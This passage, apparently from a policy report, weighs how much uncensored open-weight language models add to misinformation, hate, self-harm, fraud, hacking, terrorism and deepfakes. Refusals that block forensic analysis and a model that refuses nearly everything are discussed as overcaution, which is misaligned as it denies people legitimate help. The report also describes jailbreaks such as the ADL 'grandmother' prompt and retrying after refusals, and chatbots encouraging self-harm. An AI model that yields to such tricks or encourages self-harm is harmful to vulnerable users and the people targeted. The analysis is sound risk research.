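| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
| An uncensored model | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

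For misinformation, the uncensored model scored less than 6 points above DeepSeek R1 and less than 9 above Gemini. It scored 74 points above Claude, but an operator whom Claude refuses can switch to Gemini. The large gap is in harmful content, where the uncensored model scored more than twice as high as any other. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia treat its 80% misinformation score as a sign of critical danger, but the other models' scores suggest that most of this misinformation was available from models with their refusals intact.

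The comparison left out the original version of the uncensored model, so the effect of the modification is unknown. The ordinary models' scores also include successful jailbreaks, which take some skill. The gap would probably be wider for a less skilled operator who simply asks, although Sokhansanj's unmodified models complied with about 30% of plain requests for misinformation. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, contributed to the work.

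*Beyond Spam Bots* also describes an automated seven-day campaign against a heart medication, which supposedly reached more than 85,000 people and led 347 of them to repeat its claims. The description doesn't explain how these figures were obtained, so they are weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, only about 0.4% of the people reached repeated the claims.

Any open-weight model lets users work privately and control the slant of its output. An uncensored one adds only freedom from refusals, so users don't have to disguise their requests. This matters most for requests that are hard to disguise, such as a detailed story about a crime that a named politician never committed, and least for rewriting the news. In the Russian case, even forging leaks didn't require an uncensored model.

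A few refusals also do little to slow an automated operation. If a model refused 2% of the requests from a network that publishes 19,000 articles a month, the network would lose 380 articles or send those requests to a different model. Removing refusals therefore probably adds only a little to what misinformation operators can already do, and mostly helps the least skilled.

Uncensored models currently give the operators of influence campaigns only a small advantage over standard models. That advantage would grow if AI companies made their models much stricter about political deception. For now, the risk of losing an account is a greater obstacle to operators than refusals are, and they can avoid that risk by running any downloaded model, censored or not.

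## Hateful, sexual and self-harm content

Tests of uncensored models often group false news, threats and erotica under one heading, such as "harmful" or "unethical". Sorting this content by who it harms is more useful. A false news story does damage only if somebody believes it, while a threatening message frightens its target without deceiving anyone. An erotic story that an adult reads alone may harm nobody.

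| Class | Who suffers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Disputed, if the child is fictional | Sexual material about children, where the law covers text |
| Content that harms others | The person or group it targets | Harassment, incitement to violence |
| Content that harms the user | The person talking to the model | Encouragement of self-harm, support for a delusion |
| Lawful content that offends | Nobody, apart from taking offence | Adult fiction, crude jokes |

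Which content is illegal depends on the country. Holocaust denial, for instance, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, though it can hurt people in both countries.

### Borderline requests

Suppose a novelist asks a model to write a racist speech for a villain. The speech is lawful in the novel, though it may offend. The same speech becomes harassment if a reader pastes it into messages to a neighbour. Nothing in the novelist's request shows how the speech will end up being used.

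A moderator might ask a model for five hundred insults aimed at a religious minority, to train a filter that removes such posts. The insults harm nobody while they stay in the training set. *ToxiGen*, a collection of machine-written hate speech, serves this purpose. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, people must state their intentions on a form before using it. Publishing a model that writes insults is riskier than publishing the insults, because anyone can then use the model to write new ones aimed at a particular person.

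Sexual role-play between adult characters is lawful in many countries, but researchers sometimes count it as crime. Lin and colleagues list sexual role-play and storytelling among four "cybercriminal activities", beside hacking and malicious code, and this label would apply even to a site where every character was an adult. Most of the websites they found offer erotic role-play, so this classification largely determines how much criminal use they report.

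### Written material about children

Countries differ on whether a written story can be child sexual abuse material. *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024) compares the laws of 61 countries and lists text and fictional text separately from images. Australia's ban extends to fiction. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, cites a 2011 case in which a Tasmanian court upheld a conviction for possessing a book of fictional stories. The US Supreme Court's definition of child pornography, as doc.surf quotes it, covers material that "visually depicts" children. This excludes text, although prosecutors can still use obscenity law against it.

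Fansplaining's *The Global Crackdown on Creativity* describes the conviction of an Australian novelist whose book portrayed age role-play between a man of 45 and a woman of 18. The judge treated this as a depiction of child abuse, although both characters were adults. The law in New South Wales covers anyone who "appears to be or is implied to be" a child, and fiction was no defence. The author received an 18-month community corrections order. Chatbot role-play between adults that is lawful elsewhere could therefore be a crime in Sydney.

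Some of the most direct evidence of what people write with privately run models comes from badly configured servers. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) looked for computers left open to the internet while running a free program for local models. It found about 400 at any one time, and 117 of them exposed the text that users had sent. Of those 117, 50 showed only a standard test question, 44 showed nothing, and three ran long erotic role-plays, each on a different downloaded model. UpGuard read two of those three once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children.

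That is about one in twenty of the scenarios found on two servers in one day. UpGuard takes this as a sign of how far language models have lowered the barrier to such material, but it had no earlier figure for comparison. It read the messages but didn't test the models, so it is also unclear whether the models were uncensored in the strict sense. The counts also don't show how many people were involved. A WIRED article in the AI Incident Database adds that the leaked prompts were in at least five languages and that the researchers couldn't trace them to a website. The range of languages suggests that the prompts came from a service with customers rather than from one hobbyist.

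A second leak came from a role-play site that Lin and colleagues also studied, where a hacker stole a database of users' prompts. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that many users were trying to generate child abuse material. The prompts show demand for this material on a site that advertised itself as uncensored, but not how often the site produced it.

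Official statistics provide little information about text. *Generative AI*, a study from a United Nations institute, counts chatbot text as one form of AI-made child abuse material. It reports that about 4,700 of roughly 36 million US reports of online child exploitation in 2023 included confirmed AI-generated material, but it doesn't give a separate figure for text.

People wrote and shared such stories long before language models existed, but a model can also reply, adapt to the user and produce new material indefinitely. Running an uncensored model at home also lets the user avoid a commercial chatbot's refusals and the risk of attracting the police. If the text does harm, the marginal risk is therefore probably larger here than for propaganda.

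### Does fictional abuse harm anyone?

Supporters of a ban argue that such text makes abuse seem ordinary, so that some readers become more willing to commit it. Kuo and Raidma reject the term "child pornography" partly because it risks normalising and trivialising abuse, and if a phrase can do that, a story presumably can too. Role-play might have a stronger effect than a story because the user acts a part and the model responds. By the same reasoning, rehearsing a violent attack on an ex-partner with a chatbot every night for a month might affect a user more than reading a thriller would.

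Opponents answer that no child is involved in making a fictional text. Internet Policy Review's *Drawing the line* argues that child safety does not justify treating fiction like recorded abuse, and that the claim about normalisation has no empirical support. It says such laws harm artists, authors and LGBTQ+ communities more often than sex offenders. They can also harm children, such as a 17-year-old in Costa Rica who was arrested over artwork on her own blog. Some people go further and suggest that fiction gives would-be offenders a harmless outlet, but that claim would also need evidence.

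There is little evidence either that fiction about abuse causes abuse or that it is harmless. *Beyond Images and Videos* (2025), a review of research on written material, contrasts what is known about text with the growing literature on pictures and video. Comparing people who read such stories with people who don't wouldn't settle the question, because those already inclined to abuse may be the ones who seek them out, and researchers could hardly assign people at random to read them. The case for a ban therefore currently rests on precaution or on the view that the material is wrong in itself, while the case against it rests on freedom of expression.

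Sexual or violent text can cause harm when it is about a real person. A sexual story about a named classmate, or a detailed fantasy about killing a named teacher, can humiliate or frighten that person once somebody shares it.

### Lawful content

The other 103 scenarios that UpGuard collected did not involve children. One character on the leaking servers was a shy 21-year-old living in a college dormitory. If all 103 were lawful, a ban on erotic role-play would block about twenty lawful scenarios for each one involving a child. A model that refused only sexual content about children would still allow most of the lawful scenarios, and would suit the adults who use them as well as a model that refused nothing.

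Counting requests for erotica or violent fiction as misuse overstates the danger of uncensored models. A high compliance rate for "adult content" does not show whether anyone was hurt.

### Hatred aimed at other people

GPT-4chan is an early example of how much hateful text one person can produce. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, published the model, which he had fine-tuned on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist remarks. Kilcher started from a base model, so he had no refusals to remove. He then had bots post the model's output on the same board without telling anyone.

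According to The Next Web, the bots left over 15,000 replies in one day, more than 10% of everything on the board, and by the end they had written over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Fortune (2022) reports that many readers thought a human was writing the posts. The number of posts eventually exposed the bots.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent. He answered by asking for one concrete harm that nobody could have caused with an older model or even a simple script. This marginal-risk argument is fairly strong for that board, because readers there expected both bots and abuse. The Gradient disagrees, arguing that a finished model and the code to run it spare people the first steps of building a bot to attack a chosen person or group. Kilcher thought the remaining step was the hard one, since most websites require an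 account and 4chan itself had blocked him.

Both points are reasonable, since a model saves a harasser some work and getting past a website's defences still takes effort. But a person who wants to torment one former colleague does not have to get past those defences, because an email address is enough.

Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled it, after more than 1,400 downloads. By then several people had uploaded copies elsewhere.

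Newer research has mostly tested ordinary models. In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *The Safety Divide*, a test of 17 open-weight models as their developers had released them. Researchers gave each model ten prompts, ten times each, for a total of 170 answers per prompt. A request for Holocaust denial material produced harmful content in 14% of answers. None of the models refused a prompt about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. When asked for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, the models gave harmful answers 44% of the time, though most of the addresses were wrong.

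The results need careful interpretation because software scored the answers by searching for phrases. The list of harmful words included "racist" and "sexist", so an answer that called a claim racist could count against the model. Phrases such as "in fiction/roleplay" counted as evasion, which penalises a model for helping a novelist write a villain. The ADL also used human reviewers, but it acknowledges that some answers may still be misclassified. OpenAI's small open model scored 0.99 out of 1 largely because it refused nearly everything.

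Some of the prompts were jailbreaks. *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025), from the Jewish news agency JTA, describes one claiming that the user's grandmother had fallen downstairs and would die unless the model explained an antisemitic stereotype. The ADL calls the models easy to manipulate, but JTA found the prompts "anything but easy". Users of an uncensored model would not need such a story. The study therefore provides a baseline for comparison with uncensored models, and that baseline is already permissive.

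Hosted models don't consistently do better. In the same test, GPT-4o produced no harmful content, but the newer GPT-5 did in 26% of its answers, compared with 5% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The ADL thinks GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o partly because it often gives a partial answer where GPT-4o refused. The OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) reports that in another ADL comparison, the commercial chatbot Grok was the worst of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content. Swindle (2025), in *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews*, reports that AI tools have become common among online extremists, and illustrates the article with videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

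An uncensored model doesn't necessarily produce more hateful text than a mainstream one. The one that Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tested gave toxic answers less often than GPT-5 or Gemini. Its advantage to harassers is that it reliably complies and their requests stay private, even if they ask for a hundred threats against the same woman.

### Encouragement of self-harm

The best-documented cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm involve hosted products, though the two described here rest on allegations in court filings, not findings. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit over the death of a child who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbots formed an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him, reinforced his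 suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that Kentucky's attorney general alleged in October 2026 that the company's chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested hosted products directly. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. A second model, GPT-5.4, then marked nine kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour, from shaming the user to suggesting suicide methods.

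Between 77% and 93% of conversations with two companion services, Character.AI and Replika, had five or more such marks. The share was 83% for Grok, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The companion services became more harmful once the user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 marks per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In 71% of the planning conversations, the companion services glorified suicide, moved the user closer to it or gave information about methods.

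Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still did about as badly as the companion services. The users were simulated, and an AI judge graded the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the judge's individual decisions. Even so, the gap between the best and worst products is too large for ordinary grading errors to explain. Liao and colleagues can't say whether it comes from training, instructions or product design.

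*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that 6.2% of Replika's responses were harmful in scenarios about coping through self-harm. If each response carried the same independent risk, a user would have a 72% chance of receiving at least one harmful response in a conversation with 20 responses. In another scenario, the user described drinking every night to manage flashbacks, and Replika offered to help them continue the habit.

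Some people may also feel worse after ordinary companion use. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults talk to role-play characters for a week and then stop for a week. The characters ran on GPT-4.1, a commercial model. Participants who started with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt better while using the companion, but some had worse depressive symptoms afterwards. The study had no comparison group without a companion, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of losing them, or from changes that would have happened anyway.

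None of these studies tested an uncensored model. The closest evidence comes from *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which compared five general models on mental-health crises. It found the largest share of inappropriate responses in Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Scout, particularly on self-harm, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts, but that model still had its safety training. There is even less evidence on delusions. Liao and colleagues counted agreement with harmful beliefs but left psychosis to future work.

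Refusals are only part of what protects a person in crisis. A chatbot that only replies "I can't help with that" avoids encouraging self-harm but doesn't help the person. Better responses acknowledge the danger, ask about immediate intent and direct the user to a crisis line. Removing refusals would make a model more likely to answer a direct question about self-harm methods. It is unknown whether this would also make the model less likely to respond in these helpful ways, and the effect may depend on the removal method.

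The shortage of known cases involving uncensored models is weak evidence that they are safe. Character.AI had over 28 million monthly users in mid-2024, according to a figure cited by Deng and colleagues, and it kept conversations that lawyers could later demand. A model on a home computer may leave no record outside the machine. After the lawsuit, Character.AI restricted what minors could do on its service, and a website that runs an uncensored model could do the same. If a teenager has downloaded the model, only someone in the same house could impose such restrictions.

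## Help with fraud, hacking and violence

A language model can help a criminal by writing ready-to-use text such as a scam email, writing working code, or explaining how to do something. How much the criminal gains from a model that doesn't refuse depends on which kind of help they want.

A scam email only has to read well, and the sender can check that before sending it. Scam emails also tend to look like honest ones, so a model's refusals mainly stop people who say they are writing a scam.

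A user who can't program won't know why code fails and has to keep going back to the model, which could refuse each time. An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a long task step by step, also gives the model many chances to refuse. If a model refused 2% of steps at random, an agent would complete a hundred steps without a refusal only about 13% of the time. But the user can restart the agent. People also use much of the code for breaking into computers to test the security of their own, so it is reasonable for models to write some of it.

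Knowledge of how to kill a crowd is the hardest kind of help to get by disguising the request, because few questions about it could pass as innocent. Refusing these questions therefore withholds more than refusing to write a scam email.

### Phishing trials

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, has worked on a series of experiments that measure how many people click links in AI-written phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), people clicked links in GPT-4's emails more often than in the comparison emails, but much less often than in emails that followed a set of expert rules for deceiving people.

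A year later that difference had disappeared. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities, who were told to expect targeted marketing. GPT-4o looked each person up online, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them a personalized email. These commercial models never refused to do the research, and simple prompting got past any refusal to write the emails.

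| Trial | Comparison email | Human experts or expert rules | AI alone | AI with human help or expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| 2025, older volunteers | none | none | 11% | none |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be roughly 35% to 75%. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person. The study is therefore a poor test of writing skill, though it helps show why automation appeals to criminals. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are many targets.

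Personal detail seems to make phishing emails much more convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were. That detail comes from researching the targets, which the models in the 2024 trial did without refusing.

For the 2025 trial, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists. They sent 268 emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked. The reporters had picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to work from several dozen written by chatbots (Reuters, 2025). Meta AI, Grok and Claude wrote the five that drew clicks. Nobody clicked on the ones from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but the trial was neither designed to rank the chatbots nor large enough to do so.

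Reuters also reports that clients of the security company Proofpoint fooled their own employees with 5.8% of test emails. Counted per email, the older volunteers' rate was 4.5%. The 11% figure is higher because it is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial included no human-written scams for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective.

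A click also does not always lead to a loss. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the charge. Filters can stop some phishing emails before anyone clicks. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 genuine emails, so it is unclear how many genuine emails the model would block in a real inbox.

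No uncensored model wrote any of the emails in the 2024 and 2025 trials. Heiding and Lermen also sent six ordinary models 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four styles of request. Refusals were inconsistent. Reuters found that Grok refused a request and then granted it a few minutes later in a new session. Google retrained Gemini after learning what it had written, but couldn't have retrained a copy on a scammer's own computer.

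Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. Chatbots rarely refuse to translate. An uncensored model would mainly have helped these operations avoid losing accounts, since OpenAI says it looks for scammers and cuts them off.

### Services sold to criminals

WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023, was one of the first chatbots sold to criminals. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. WormGPT cost €109 a month and earned more than $28,000 in two months, a good income for one seller but equivalent to only a little over 200 monthly subscriptions. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services but never received access, and users of underground forums complained of the same thing.

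It is also unclear how many of these services ran on uncensored models. Lin, Liao and colleagues classify five of the 14 as using uncensored models, three as using jailbreaks and one as using an ordinary model, and give no classification for the other five, including WormGPT. But their definition of "uncensored" covers any model that will freely produce harmful content. The code, network traffic or description of four of the five services in that category pointed to OpenAI's hosted models, and only one service led back to a downloadable model that somebody had uncensored.

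Some of the services wrote malicious code that compiled and evaded antivirus software, and one wrote phishing emails that passed a spam filter, but most were poor at building fake websites.

Three years later, sellers were making similar promises at lower prices. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that the security company Sophos found in August 2026. It was listed at $35 to $75 a month in the forum advertisement and $22 to about $47 on its own website. The seller claimed to have built a 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos couldn't confirm that and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

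When Sophos asked for a simple program to control somebody else's computer, the cheapest version of the service supplied code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so they didn't establish whether the malware works. Sophos considers the service more stable than a jailbreak of a mainstream chatbot.

Criminals also use mainstream models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes them selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared accounts and brokered keys, swapping jailbreaks, and advertising for skilled prompt writers. Many of their claims about AI-made malware are unverified, and criminals on these forums boast to advertise themselves. Some forum members don't believe the claims, while others worry that AI will take their work. Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals regularly used generative AI to deceive people.

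### Attacks in autumn 2026

Reports from attack investigators are better evidence than advertisements. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November, reports a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. Attackers had taken agent software made for testing an organisation's own defences and used it against others. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

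The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents also generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect, although future agents may be harder to detect.

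Even a familiar type of attack can add harm. In the formula for marginal risk, agents that are cheap to run raise the number of attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. For example, a dentist's office with an outdated server may have been safe mostly because nobody had bothered to attack it.

The agency wrote about open models rather than uncensored ones, and attackers may not need to remove a model's refusals. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. The agent found and exploited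 a database flaw within 90 minutes, without being told how.

The evidence for a rise is recent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The view that AI brings nothing new may not last. On 1 December the agency responded to a test in which two AI models solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in the network for the models to find, and that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

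Refusals can also hinder victims of attacks. Cisco Talos reports that during a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main hosted model refused to analyse the forensic data. Student defenders had the same problem in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied.

### Terrorism and other violence

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran the pilot test that found hedged compliance in 15% of answers. It collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. About a third of the answers gave practical help with weapons or mass killings that went beyond what a web search would have found. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research. Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but answered around two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection.

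Two of the 27 models were uncensored, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. All 27 models together refused 57% of requests outright, so the 25 ordinary ones refused about 61% if each model received the same number. Removing refusals therefore seems to raise the share of these requests a model answers from about 39% to about 95%, a much larger change than the NATO centre's test suggested for misinformation. But every request in the pilot was a single plain question, so a persistent user would get more help from the ordinary models than these figures indicate.

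Nine models gave accurate, usable instructions for at least one dangerous task. Only two models in the test were uncensored, so at least seven of the nine still had their refusals.

The organisation's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, linked to more than 70 deaths. A link doesn't mean that the attacker would have failed without AI, and the total doesn't separate ordinary models from uncensored ones. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

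The same report contains less evidence about uncensored models. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups, reported that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The claim could be a boast. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that removes refusals. This shows that criminals know about these tools, but not that anybody used one in a crime. Researchers also demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress in April. A demonstration can show what a model will say, but not how often people ask for such help.

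A model's encouragement may matter as much as the information it provides. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some modified models respond enthusiastically to a bomb plan, and he worries about the effect on people with nobody else to talk to. Tech Against Terrorism similarly argues that a model that withholds dangerous instructions can still settle a person's doubts over a long conversation. A search engine would be unlikely to cause this kind of harm, but neither source has data on how often, if ever, models do.

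Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists more efficient rather than transform what they can do, because terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. The director of Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but replies that an uncensored model on a private computer is that kind of technology, and no company monitors its use. He may be right about its appeal, but being easy to use would not make it decisive, because a plot can still fail if somebody talks or the device doesn't work.

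### What criminals could use instead

Instead of an uncensored model, a person could use a search engine, a jailbreak, or a stolen or resold account. For writing a scam email, an uncensored model has little advantage over giving an ordinary chatbot a vaguely worded request. It does save time for someone who sends thousands of different messages, and their access to it can't be revoked.

Hackers have a harder choice because they need a model that is capable as well as compliant. A resold account may give them one of the best models, but that model will still refuse some requests, and the provider can close the account during an attack. An uncensored model will keep working, though often less well. The British agency saw attackers using both open models and resold access but didn't say which was more common. Attackers can also use an uncensored model and a stronger, safety-trained one in turn,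 as researchers did in the ransomware experiment that Sokhansanj cites.

Somebody planning violence can already use a search engine, but a language model may help more when the answer is scattered over twenty pages, or when the person doesn't understand what they have found and needs to ask again. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that AI is much like a search engine, a system for processing and retrieving information. That comparison is reasonable for a fact on a public page, but less convincing in these harder cases. A jailbreak can help with them too, but the request is hard to disguise, and the conversation stays on a company's servers. Planning violence is probably where an uncensored model adds the most per user, although very few of its users will want it for this.

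### As open models catch up

An uncensored model can't be much more capable than the open model it came from. This limit stopped mattering for scam emails some time ago, and it matters less each year for hacking. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, open-weight models are now extremely useful for organising several kinds of attack. An independent evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, could compete with leading closed models from two months earlier on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

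In July, British and American government testers found that its successor, Kimi K3, was still some way behind the most capable American systems. In a practice attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those systems. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write code that exploits flaws, so an attacker would have gained little by removing them. In June, MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber.

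Uncensored models become more dangerous as open models improve, but the risk they add beyond what attackers can already do depends on the alternatives. If a hosted model of the same ability is on sale and easy to jailbreak, an uncensored one mainly adds privacy and convenience. It adds far more when companies withhold an ability. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly, because it could find software flaws and combine them about as well as highly skilled people. Attackers can't jailbreak a model they can't reach, but an open model of equal ability would be available to everyone, and its refusals could be removed.

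The gap between open and closed models therefore gives defenders a head start, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Security researchers told NPR that companies doing this may still have the advantage. But a six-month lead does little for an organisation that takes a year to install an update, and the attacks that the British agency described in November exploited weaknesses that the victims could have fixed long before.

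## What language models contribute to deepfakes

Most deepfakes come from image, video and voice models. A language model can help by writing a script for a cloned voice, a prompt for an image generator, code, or a caption that misleads people about what they are seeing. Some commercial chatbots also generate images, and their refusals matter much more than those of text-only models.

The marginal risk of each kind of help depends on whether the person would still have made the deepfake if the model had refused.

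### How image and voice models work

An image generator learns from pictures paired with descriptions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a widely used design in which developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description.

A model trained this way can draw people in general, and perhaps some celebrities, but it was not trained on pictures of the user's neighbour. To make a deepfake of her, the user has to supply photographs, either for the model to edit or for further training. A voice model likewise needs a recording of the person it will imitate.

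An image generator can produce deepfakes without a chatbot. It has its own component for converting a description into numbers, and that component doesn't refuse requests.

### Scripts and descriptions

Just before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) calls this the first known large-scale use of voice cloning to deter Americans from voting. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician in New Orleans produced it for a political consultant.

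A political consultant can write a short phone message without help, so a refusal from a language model would not have stopped this call. Nor would it stop a caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble. A model is more useful when the caller doesn't speak the victim's language, or when the fake voice has to answer the victim's questions. But most of those answers would be everyday conversation, and ordinary chatbots already translate for scam compounds and answer victims' questions.

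The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has come closest to testing how language models respond to requests for help with deepfakes. Lawrence Norden, who worked on the study, describes it in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked major chatbots to help them create fake evidence of election fraud, and all the chatbots helped them think about how to word requests so that the results would convince people. When the researchers then asked for 100 prompts to paste into any image generator, most of the chatbots refused, on the grounds that this would help spread deceptive material.

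Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote all 100 prompts. It warned that some could lead to civil unrest, but noted that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. When the researchers later repeated the test, Grok left out that remark but still wrote the prompts. Every AI tool they then tried produced at least some deceptive images or other media, many of them very convincing.

Most of the refusals held, but they made no difference because one compliant chatbot, Grok, was enough to supply the prompts. If Grok had also refused, the researchers could have written the prompts themselves, since describing a man stuffing ballots into a drop box takes one sentence. Using a chatbot to write a hundred such descriptions saves perhaps an afternoon of typing.

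The test covers only elections, and Norden doesn't give refusal rates or mention an uncensored model. No published study seems to compare uncensored and ordinary language models on requests for help with sexual or political deepfakes. The case that uncensored language models contribute to deepfakes therefore rests mostly on what they could plausibly do.

### Code and captions

Language models can write programs that prepare photographs, run an image generator or connect it to a website. Little of this code is specific to deepfakes. Adapting an image model to a person's face takes much the same code as adapting it to a dog or a brand of shoe, so an ordinary chatbot has no reason to refuse unless the user explains what the pictures are for. Even a refusal might delay a beginner by only an evening, because people who can't program can use ready-made software, and Hawkins and colleagues found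 scores of online tutorials.

Code could matter more to somebody who wants to make fakes in bulk, such as the operator of a website that sells fake nude pictures. Such a site needs customer accounts, a payment system and regular repairs, and a model could help with all three. But these are ordinary web programming tasks, so even a model that refuses to discuss nude pictures could help with them.

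A false caption can make a picture harmful without changing it. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Brennan Center test in which researchers asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A caption could still have presented the mail as ballots, and a person can write one in seconds. A language model would help mainly with volume, for example by producing the same caption in thirty languages.

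Ordinary chatbots also supply false context without being asked to deceive. The Brennan Center showed AI-generated images to chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Some credited the pictures to real photographers or linked them to real events, Norden told Hendrix. A user who wants to check a suspicious picture could therefore end up more convinced that it is real. Refusals can't prevent this, because it is reasonable to ask whether a photo is genuine.

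### Image models adapted to real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues searched two large public collections of image models for versions adapted to depict a particular person. On the site where most of these versions appeared, they found 34,439 that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity". People had downloaded these about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024, an average of roughly 430 times each. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images. The study doesn't count victims, and its download figures don't show how many deepfakes people made, because one downloaded model can produce any number of pictures.

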